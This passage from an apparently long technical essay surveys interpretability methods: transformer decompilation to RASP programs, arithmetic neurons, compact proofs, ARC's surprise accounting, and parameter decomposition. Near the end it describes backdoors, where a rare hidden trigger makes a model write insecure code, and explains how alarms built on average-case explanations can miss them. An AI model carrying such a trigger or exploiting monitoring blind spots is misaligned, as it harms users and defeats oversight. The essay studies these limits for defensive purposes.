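Another approach is to train networks that are easy to convert into programs. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer so that everything it could learn corresponded to a readable program, as described in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) continues this approach with a transformer whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position,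 and each small feedforward unit usually combines two numbers. Such networks are useful for studying algorithms, but their programs don't show what an ordinary transformer does.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that solved it perfectly and examined its hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. After labeling the clusters, they could describe the whole network with lookup tables and convert the tables into Python by searching for short formulas.

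This method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, could not solve from examples. It chose the labels by trying every way of assigning bits to clusters (24 ways for four clusters) and keeping the one that gave the shortest program. So it used brevity to choose both the alignment map and the formulas.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues start with GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. They translate each entire network into a very long program, then shorten the program.

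The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is a token vector $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$. If $M$ combines a head's query and key matrices, then the score between positions $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) is

$$(e_i+p_i)M(e_j+p_j)^{\top} = e_iMe_j^{\top}+e_iMp_j^{\top}+p_iMe_j^{\top}+p_iMp_j^{\top}.$$

The term $e_iMe_j^{\top}$ depends only on the two tokens, so its values for all pairs form a grid with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A person can read this grid without knowing the network's internal directions. The other three terms give similar grids for positions, or for tokens against positions. Each term becomes a `select` line in D-RASP, the researchers' dialect of RASP, and that line includes the term's grid. The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of tokens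 and a weighted average of positions.

Layer normalisation makes the parts of the sum in the residual stream inseparable. Before each block, it divides each vector by a measure of the vector's spread, which depends on all the parts at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing this measure with a fixed scale has almost no effect on the network's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement has no effect at all, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network for every input, and the program's variables determine the residual stream at every layer.

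The program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every route through the network. With four heads per layer, each variable can pass through any of the heads or around them, so one variable becomes five. Splitting the feedforward block into a part for each variable doubles that to ten. Two variables at the start become 20,000 after four layers, and because the `select` lines pair them up, the program has 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, the program for GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than $10^{32}$ lines. Huang and colleagues avoid writing the program out in full by pruning large groups of lines first and individual lines later.

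The pruning stage trains a switch for each connection. A connection that is switched off passes on a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training balances keeping the pruned network's predictions close to the original's against leaving as few connections as possible. This stage also trains the fixed scales that replace layer normalisation.

They then try to replace the remaining grids and feedforward functions with simple primitives from a small library, such as "the key equals the query", "the key is one position before the query" and "keep only the largest entry". Where no primitive works, they push the numbers in a grid towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to read the result from a plot.

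A program counts as a success if it gives the same prediction as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Two predictions are the same only if every token matches. Among the pruned versions that pass, the researchers keep the shortest.

### A program for copying a list

One of the networks has two layers with one head each, and copies a list of numbers in which none occurs twice. Given a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator, it returns the four numbers and an end marker. Here is the extracted program, without its extra rules for the markers:

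```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Line 1 matches every position with the one before it, so `a1` holds the previous token. At the number 23 it holds 14, and at 6 it holds 23. If the network has just returned 14, line 3 matches that token with the position where `a1` is also 14, which is the position of 23 in the list. Line 4 fetches the token there, and line 5 gives 23 the highest score. The same steps then lead from 23 to 6 and from 6 to 9. Line 6 gives the end marker (EOS) a small constant preference, so the program outputs EOS once no number is left to copy. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models by hand, and they call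 it an induction head.

The steps also show where the program would fail. If 14 occurred twice in the list, followed once by 23 and once by 6, line 3 would match both places and `a2` would be a mixture of 23 and 6. Nobody could learn this from seeing the program correctly copy lists without repeats.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it remains accurate on the longer inputs. The tasks comprised 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For a formal language, the network has to predict which symbols may come next. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best.

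| Kind of task | Length-generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying a string with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones.

The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent letter. A one-layer network for this task has a 56-line translation, and a four-layer network has the 16,201,616-line translation. Pruning reduced both translations to the same three lines, which average the tokens over all positions, use the averages as scores and turn the scores into a prediction. Bakalova (2026) explains this program and three others in a blog post with the same title as the study.

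Length generalisation and successful decompilation did not always occur together when the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. All ten networks trained to copy strings with no repeated pair of neighbouring tokens generalised, but the method decompiled only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, yet the method decompiled two.

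A person also has to read more than the number of lines suggests. The sorting program has five lines, but its `select` line contains a grid for 150 numbers, which has at least 22,500 entries, and no primitive matched the program's feedforward function. The grid follows a simple pattern, in which each number attends most to the numbers slightly above it, but the program stores the entries instead of that rule. Across all the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the feedforward ones. Inserting primitives also lowered the match in two of the programs, from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%, so the published versions fall short of the 90% standard that their pruned versions had met.

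### Is the short program still the network's own?

A replica written from outputs doesn't indicate where its variables might be in the network. In a D-RASP program, the weights supply the alignment map. For example, the variable `a1` is the average of the token lists under a particular head's attention. Researchers therefore don't have to train a flexible map that might perform part of the computation itself.

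The method can therefore distinguish between networks that behave alike. Huang and colleagues extracted different programs from two trained versions of a network that copies strings with unique pairs. In one program, the feedforward block combines the current token and the two before it into a single variable with an entry for every possible triple. The other program uses only `select` and `aggregate`. Both networks copy almost perfectly, so their outputs would hardly reveal this difference.

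Pruned programs share some of the weakness of replicas, because the researchers accept them based on their outputs. A good match shows that the remaining connections are enough for the task, given the learned constants, but not that the intact network relies on them. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly in one small network, and a four-layer transformer cut to three lines could contain many such alternatives. Some evidence suggests that the choice of circuit isn't arbitrary. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different size penalties, and for 17 of 21 networks every successful run kept a set of connections that either contained the published set or was contained in it. For ten of them, every run gave the same program. But all these runs used the same search method, which might favour the same circuit each time.

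Fitting adds further freedom, because the researchers refit the feedforward functions after splitting them, as well as fitting the constants and scales. They also train the leftover grids on the original task, which could pull a program towards the right answer where the network makes a mistake, although they stop training if the program's match to the network falls too far.

Removing the kept connections from the full network would be a useful further check. If the network still worked, the program would describe a route that is sufficient but not necessary. An interchange intervention on `a1` would test the program's steps more directly, and would be unusually clean here because the translation already gives the variable's location.

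### Components that store facts

All of this assumes that there is a short program to find, but some components don't have one. Suppose a feedforward block returns the birthdays of 1,000 people. Each date takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, so the dates take about 8,500 bits, and hardly any list of that kind has a much shorter description. A program of a few lines would be wrong about nearly everyone, so the faithful account is the long table. Under a minimal sufficient statistic, the dates would even count as accidents, although the block does nothing but store them.

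A lookup table can be the faithful account even when a short formula gives the same outputs. Tracr turns any function with finitely many inputs into a lookup table in the weights. If someone compiled the digit formula `(a+b)%10`, the network would hold an entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits. A decompiler that returned the formula would recover what the programmer wrote but misdescribe how the network computes the answer.

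### Thousands of narrow rules

A large collection of narrow rules, each covering some of the inputs, falls between a table and a formula. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use such a collection to do arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68, with all numbers up to about 1,000.

Nikankin and colleagues first swapped activations between arithmetic problems to find which parts of the model matter. The correct answer could be read from the last position only from layer 16 onwards. In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for nearly all of the model's performance, or 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The researchers then compared the problems that activate each neuron most with simple patterns, and 91% of the neurons fitted at least one. One neuron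 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the result has a certain remainder, or when both numbers are the same. When the answer is 158, many neurons each raise its score slightly, and together they put it first. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

To test the idea, they set the neurons for one kind of pattern to zero. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and by less on other problems. This supports the claim that the labels roughly describe what the neurons do. But a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to get its label, and the researchers had chosen the patterns by looking at the neurons.

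At a guess of 50 bits per rule, such a bag of 3,200 rules takes 160,000 bits. A table of all sums up to 1,000 takes about 5 million bits, and the formula `a+b` takes 24. If the model does use the bag of rules, the formula is the best short summary of its answers but a poor account of how it computes them.

Whether the neurons form an unordered bag is a separate question. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided between researchers who find structured procedures and researchers who find pattern matching. Those who find pattern matching can point to models that add well but fail when the problem uses unfamiliar symbols, or that give different answers to $a+b$ and $b+a$.

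Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a much more compact description of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied the first two models. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, where the position goes once around every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. Attention heads bring the representations of $a$ and $b$ together, and feedforward blocks turn them into the representation of $a+b$. In GPT-J, they replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted waves of these periods, which kept about 75% of the original performance.

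The two accounts may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron whose activation rises and falls every 10 units of the sum is most active for sums with one particular last digit, so on its own it seems to follow a rule about remainders. A neuron whose activation rises and falls over a much longer interval seems to follow a rule about a range. The circles appear only when researchers consider the neurons together. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama-3.1-8B are arranged this way, though the model could still solve some problems without them.

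This doesn't mean that a formula has replaced the bag of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the two numbers, and their description fitted Llama less well than the other models. They also allow that the algorithm may be one of several methods the models use. But it would have been a mistake in 2024 to conclude that no shorter account existed just because a careful study had found thousands of separate rules.

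Later work also shows that the rules apply across different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons for each form overlapped most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the shared neurons mostly kept the same type of pattern across all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. This doesn't show how the model found the answer, because copying late neurons that raise the right answer's score may simply transfer that answer to the failed run.

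### Choosing the unit

The arithmetic case suggests that whether a short program exists depends partly on which quantity the program has to reproduce. Suppose one activation records whether a word is a verb and another records whether it starts with a capital letter. A short program can reproduce either activation with one rule. If a researcher studies their sum and difference instead, a program for either quantity needs both rules. With a thousand activations mixed together, every mixture could need a thousand rules, and someone who studied only the mixtures might conclude that the network has no simple parts.

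The output of a feedforward block is a mixture of this kind, because each number in it is a weighted sum over all the block's neurons. Many researchers expected the neurons to be little better, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. So they trained substitutes such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B, using the task of making a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are".

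For each kind of unit, Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's preference for the right verb. They also checked that removing the set destroyed the preference, which match accuracy does not test. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of block outputs. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, around 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect result, which is about as few units as the trained features required. Arora and colleagues suggest that neuron circuits can be this small because the nonlinear function in the block acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping different things in different neurons.

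Even a program for only two hundred neurons may not be short, because each neuron could need a long description. Subject-verb agreement in template sentences is also a narrow task. In arithmetic, a single neuron seems too small a unit, because the circles are visible only in groups. Anyone who reports that a component has no short program should therefore try dividing it in more than one way, into larger groups as well as smaller parts.

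### No short program, or none found?

No general procedure can prove that a component lacks a short program, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Researchers can only collect evidence that no such program exists, and a failed search is weak evidence until they know which programs it would have missed.

Huang and colleagues regard most of their failures as informative. They argue that a network that doesn't length-generalise probably relies on heuristics, so there is no reason to expect it to have a short D-RASP program. They accept that the method could also miss a short program that exists, for instance when the network needs ordinary layer normalisation, but they describe this as uncommon. That seems to understate the problem, because five of the 14 networks that generalised on formal languages failed for this reason. One of them recognises strings of the letter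 a whose length is a multiple of four, and it was perfectly accurate at up to three times its training length. It couldn't do that with a stored list of training examples, so it must have some rule that extends to longer strings, and D-RASP may lack an operation that the rule uses. Keeping ordinary layer normalisation didn't solve the problem, because most of these networks still needed many of their connections.

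Whether a network has a short program also depends on the range of inputs. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on long ones. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match the network only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled and the other three still could not. The three that could be decompiled had short programs for the inputs they could handle, but their erratic behaviour beyond 50 tokens had no short description. A claim that no short program exists should therefore state the inputs it covers, along with the language and the unit.

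Failing on long inputs doesn't prove that a component is complex either. A rule that ignores everything after the fiftieth token can be written in one line, and it would fail on longer inputs as a bag of heuristics would.

Controls would make a failed search more informative. Researchers could compile short RASP programs into networks, adjust the weights to resemble trained ones, as Sun and Toneva did, and check how often the search recovers the program. If it misses half of them, its failure on a real component is only weak evidence that no short program exists. They could also train a network on random pairs of inputs and outputs, for which a short program almost certainly doesn't exist. If the search returned a short program with a 90% match for that network, either the scoring would be faulty or the program's fitted parts would contain the table of pairs.

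The component itself can also provide evidence. If it stores separate facts, it should be possible to change one without affecting the others, and the component should return nothing useful for a person or word that was not in the training data. If it follows a rule, it should handle new cases, and damaging it should affect many cases at once. Nikankin and colleagues' results fall in between. Removing the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy most on problems that fit the pattern, but accuracy also fell on others, and most answers stayed correct. Either separate but overlapping rules or a few circles, each spread over many neurons, would produce that result.

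## How much accuracy may a simpler explanation give up?

Huang and colleagues accepted a decompiled program if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. A limit of 99% would have meant longer programs and more failures, while a limit of 50% would have let through shorter programs that miss more. Anyone who looks for a program has to set such a limit, even if only by deciding when to stop. Here are some of the options for the digit component:

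| Program | Bits | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `0` | 8 | 10 |
| `a+b` | 24 | 55 |
| `(a+b)%10` | 64 | 100 |
| Lookup table | 332 | 100 |

The first three programs get more accurate as they get longer, while the lookup table adds only length. If $L(E)$ is the length of an explanation $E$ in bits and $d(E)$ is its error, the fidelity–simplicity frontier is the curve

$$D(\ell) = \min\{\, d(E) : L(E) \le \ell \,\},$$

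which gives the smallest error that an explanation of at most $\ell$ bits can have.

The two ends of the curve are useless. An empty explanation is as simple as possible but explains nothing. A copy of the network's weights has no error, but anyone studying the network already has them. A two-part code selects a point in between by counting a bit of corrections the same as a bit of program. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to treat the two separately. They argue that researchers have the network's exact weights, so it isn't noisy data, and they can look for the simplest explanation whose error stays below a limit that the user chooses. With a limit of 50% wrong answers, the simplest acceptable program in the table is `a+b`, which leaves out the fact that the component drops the tens digit.

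### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured such a trade-off in networks small enough to test on every input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feedforward block, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

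The networks work in a simple way. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, whatever the last number in the sequence is, and the head copies what it attends to. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 49, then 50 gets more than three times as much attention, so the network returns 50.

To evaluate this explanation, Gross and colleagues used it to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof includes a general argument that the result of a certain calculation on a network's weights never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

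| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million, and needs no explanation. The cubic proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate paths through the network, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on all such sequences that can be made from the numbers in a more varied sequence, it must be right on that sequence too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof is about four million times shorter.

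The sub-cubic proof also uses what the researchers had learned about attention. Because small numbers get so little of it, the proof groups them together and assumes that the network always receives the most harmful one. This makes the calculation another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. The networks are as accurate as before, but the guarantee is lower because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

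Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ values. Once the network is split into paths, most of the remaining values are in three 64-by-64 grids. Across 102 proof strategies, those that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. This is partly expected, because a calculation with fewer values to examine should take fewer steps.

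The other finding is more useful for judging explanations. Several of the proofs replace the grid of attention scores with a much simpler one, built from a single column and a single row. The simpler grid fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and where it fits better, a proof of the same length gives a higher guarantee. The relationship is loose, though. Even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

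The guarantee also depends on how carefully the proof handles its errors. Suppose two error terms depend on the same number in the sequence. A crude proof takes the worst value of each, even if no single number could produce both. Gross and colleagues shifted most of the shared part into one term, which raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702. This improvement relies on knowing which quantities hardly vary, but a low guarantee can still result from either a crude proof or a poor explanation.

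Small errors are the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, ten thousand independent errors of 0.001, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 10. The errors can grow with each further layer, and these networks had only one.

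### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that don't affect its behaviour, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

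ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a best guess made by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, drafted one for the networks that find a maximum. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its result is much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. The estimate isn't guaranteed, because someone might later point out structure that changes it.

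Without a guarantee, researchers need another way to compare explanations. ARC adds two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left in the outcome}.$$

The first counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the outcome still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

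| What the explanation points out | In the explanation | Left in the outcome | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE output carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, and it reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.42 bits.

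The circuit has two halves of the same shape, which feed into that last gate. Comparing their NOT gates takes another 15 bits, one for each pair of matching positions, and shows that the halves tend to disagree. This raises the estimated chance of TRUE to about 78%. Seven more bits for the remaining gates show that the second half is always the opposite of the first. One half is therefore always true, so the output is always TRUE.

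A replica of this circuit would need only one character, because `1` matches all 256 outputs. It takes eight bits, far less than 23, but doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way. In ARC's accounting, merely asserting the outcome would presumably leave all 256 bits of surprise in place. The method takes the circuit as given and is used to find what in it makes the outcome likely. It can therefore distinguish an explanation from a replica, whereas an ordinary two-part code for the outputs would favor the replica.

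The third row shows a problem for automating the search. The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although it makes up most of the final explanation. An algorithm that required a clear gain at every step would have stopped at the OR gate.

ARC also accepts a lookup table as an explanation if the network has memorised some facts and no other explanation has a lower total. This rule gives the right answer for the imaginary feedforward block that stores 1,000 birthdays.

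The answer is less clear for a network trained on real text. Suppose it has memorised the phases of the Moon and the times of the tides as separate facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would have less surprise in it, but would make a connection that the network doesn't. Some facts also have no explanation inside the network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of ARC's researchers points out that how often people ask for homework help can't be learned from the weights, so somebody has to measure it. He would allow sampling for facts about the world but not for facts about the network, because training may have optimised the network to look good, while nobody has optimised the world that way. The same update admits that ARC has no complete account of how to encode structure and doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

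### Splitting up the weights

Another way to shorten an explanation without writing a separate program is to divide the weights themselves into parts and describe only the parts that matter for each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of lists of the same length, which they call parameter components. Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements:

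- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each one is simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

These requirements come from minimum description length. The goal is to use as few bits as possible to describe which mechanisms the network uses on a typical input and what those mechanisms are.

APD worked in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One network compresses 40 features into 10 numbers, and APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. In another, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function. Some of these components also computed part of a second function, and this became more common when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

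APD required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust method that requires less computation. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method builds components from very simple matrices and learns to predict which components matter, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

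Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, and split the other 24 into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. Their results amount to a frontier for a real language model:

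| What runs | Loss | Training compute for the same loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All the pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity by about 26%. The same change looks much worse in the last column. With only its important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after less than an eighth of its training. Both figures are correct, so anyone who sets a limit on the error should say which one it applies to.

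Bushnaq and colleagues also had to guard against explanations that are just lookup tables. Such an explanation could have a separate component for each training text, chosen so that the network gives the right output on that text when it runs with this component alone, plus one leftover component so that they all add up correctly. It would need only one component per input and make no errors on the training data, but it would reveal nothing about how the network works.

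They therefore require that the unimportant components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and not only all together. The invented components fail this test because a component made for one text interferes with the others whenever it stays in. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination of removals, and the components have to withstand it.

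An adversary can find sets of supposedly unimportant pieces that the model can't do without. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means that they are identical. The divergence was 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so the predictions no longer had anything to do with the original's.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals someone might realistically make, and on what data, rather than aiming for complete resistance, since a determined adversary can also exploit random noise in parts of the network that play almost no role. They accept that the short description is then only mostly faithful and could fail in extremely rare cases. Their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for the models people care about, but one commenter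 doubts that transformers are sparse enough for it.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what the description length should measure. Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the description length of the weights in use, but they want a short description of the computation, which also depends on how the pieces interact at the neurons. They call their measure a proxy and say that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

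Gauderis and colleagues address part of this problem in theory. Their compositional description length has three terms:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part}) + L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The first two describe how a model divides into parts and what each part computes. The last counts the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts that people understand, and it plays a similar role to the bits counted for an alignment map. Suppose that a model takes 10,000 bits to describe and 2,000 to interpret, and that someone rearranges it into parts that take only 7,000 bits to describe but 6,000 to interpret because they are so unfamiliar. The description is shorter, but the explanation has grown from 12,000 bits to 13,000. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, a rearrangement is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits of description as it adds in interpretation.

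The criterion is hard to apply because the effort of interpreting an explanation depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening the description always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. Their result depends largely on that assumption, and they report no experiments that would test it. They also set the error limit for each part separately, so that an explanation can't pass on a good overall score if it describes one part badly. The whole is exactly right if every part is, but small errors in the parts can compound, as Gross and colleagues found when they simplified several matrices at once.

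### One input in a million

Match scores, perplexity and the accuracy in most of these results are averages over inputs, and an average barely registers rare behaviour. Suppose that a component follows a short program except on one input in a million, where it does something completely different. A researcher who tests the program on 10,000 random inputs will miss the exception with a probability of

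$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

It takes about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

Description length doesn't help if the exception isn't in the sample, because there is nothing to correct and any code that describes the exception only makes the explanation longer. Even a researcher who had guessed the exception would have to delete it to get the shortest description. Including the exception does shorten the total description once there is enough data, but that can take a very large sample. For a component that returns a digit, each correction takes about 25 bits, mostly to identify the input it applies to. If the exception takes 200 bits of code, including it shortens the total after about eight million inputs. If it takes 20,000 bits, roughly the length estimated earlier for one of Claude's attention programs, that takes about 800 million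 inputs.

Brute force would find every exception in the networks of Gross and colleagues. Their cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31%, so nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences could still have wrong answers. But the proof certifies particular sequences, so any exception must be among the others. A test on random inputs provides less, because it establishes nothing definite about the sequences it didn't include.

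Whether a rare error matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants code that takes less compute can usually accept one odd result in a million. A researcher who wants to know what most heads do on ordinary text can ignore it, as can someone who uses a program to come up with hypotheses to test. In each case, an error does limited harm, and the total harm falls as errors become rarer.

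High average accuracy is not enough when a single failure could do serious harm, or when somebody may be trying to cause one. A model that processes a billion inputs a day would meet a one-in-a-million exception about 1,000 times a day. If the exception is a hidden trigger that makes the model write insecure code, an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary text. An explanation that is right on average can't show that a model has no backdoor or that it will never take some dangerous action. An alarm built on such an explanation may also miss the exception, because it monitors the mechanism that the model normally uses, which the exception may bypass.

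One remedy is to measure the error only on the inputs that matter most, which the framework of Gauderis and colleagues allows. This works if the researcher knows which inputs those are. Measuring the worst-case error over all inputs avoids that problem but brings back the difficulties with proofs.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

ARC now wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's structure, and to do it better than random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about three million. The shortcut relies on the conditions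 being independent, and establishing that requires understanding the network. If the three conditions always occurred together, a catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely.

ARC calls the general form of this goal the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any kind of network, there is an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation, uses no more computing time than a given number of random samples, and has an average error no larger than that of sampling. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. The main idea is that the estimator may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough argument predicts an average output of 0 for a network whose input consists of $n$ yes-or-no values, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. ARC's estimator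 must answer $100/2^n$, unless the explanation gives it a reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

An early version of the principle had a loophole because an explanation could simply state the right average. Such an explanation is short and, like the replica, gives the correct output without any of the reasons. ARC closed the loophole by requiring the same explanation to work for many different questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation was written. A list of all the answers would be too long.

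ARC has given up simplicity for human readers. Its explanations may be about as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will read them. This puts them near the end of the fidelity–simplicity frontier where the explanation is the network itself. When the weights are random, the estimator can calculate from them alone. Training adds structure that can make such an estimate inaccurate, and the explanation is meant to identify that structure.

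So far the results are mostly for networks and problems without learned structure. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several random problems from mathematics and computer science. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier work, methods that use a network's internals also estimate the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling does. Trained networks are much harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

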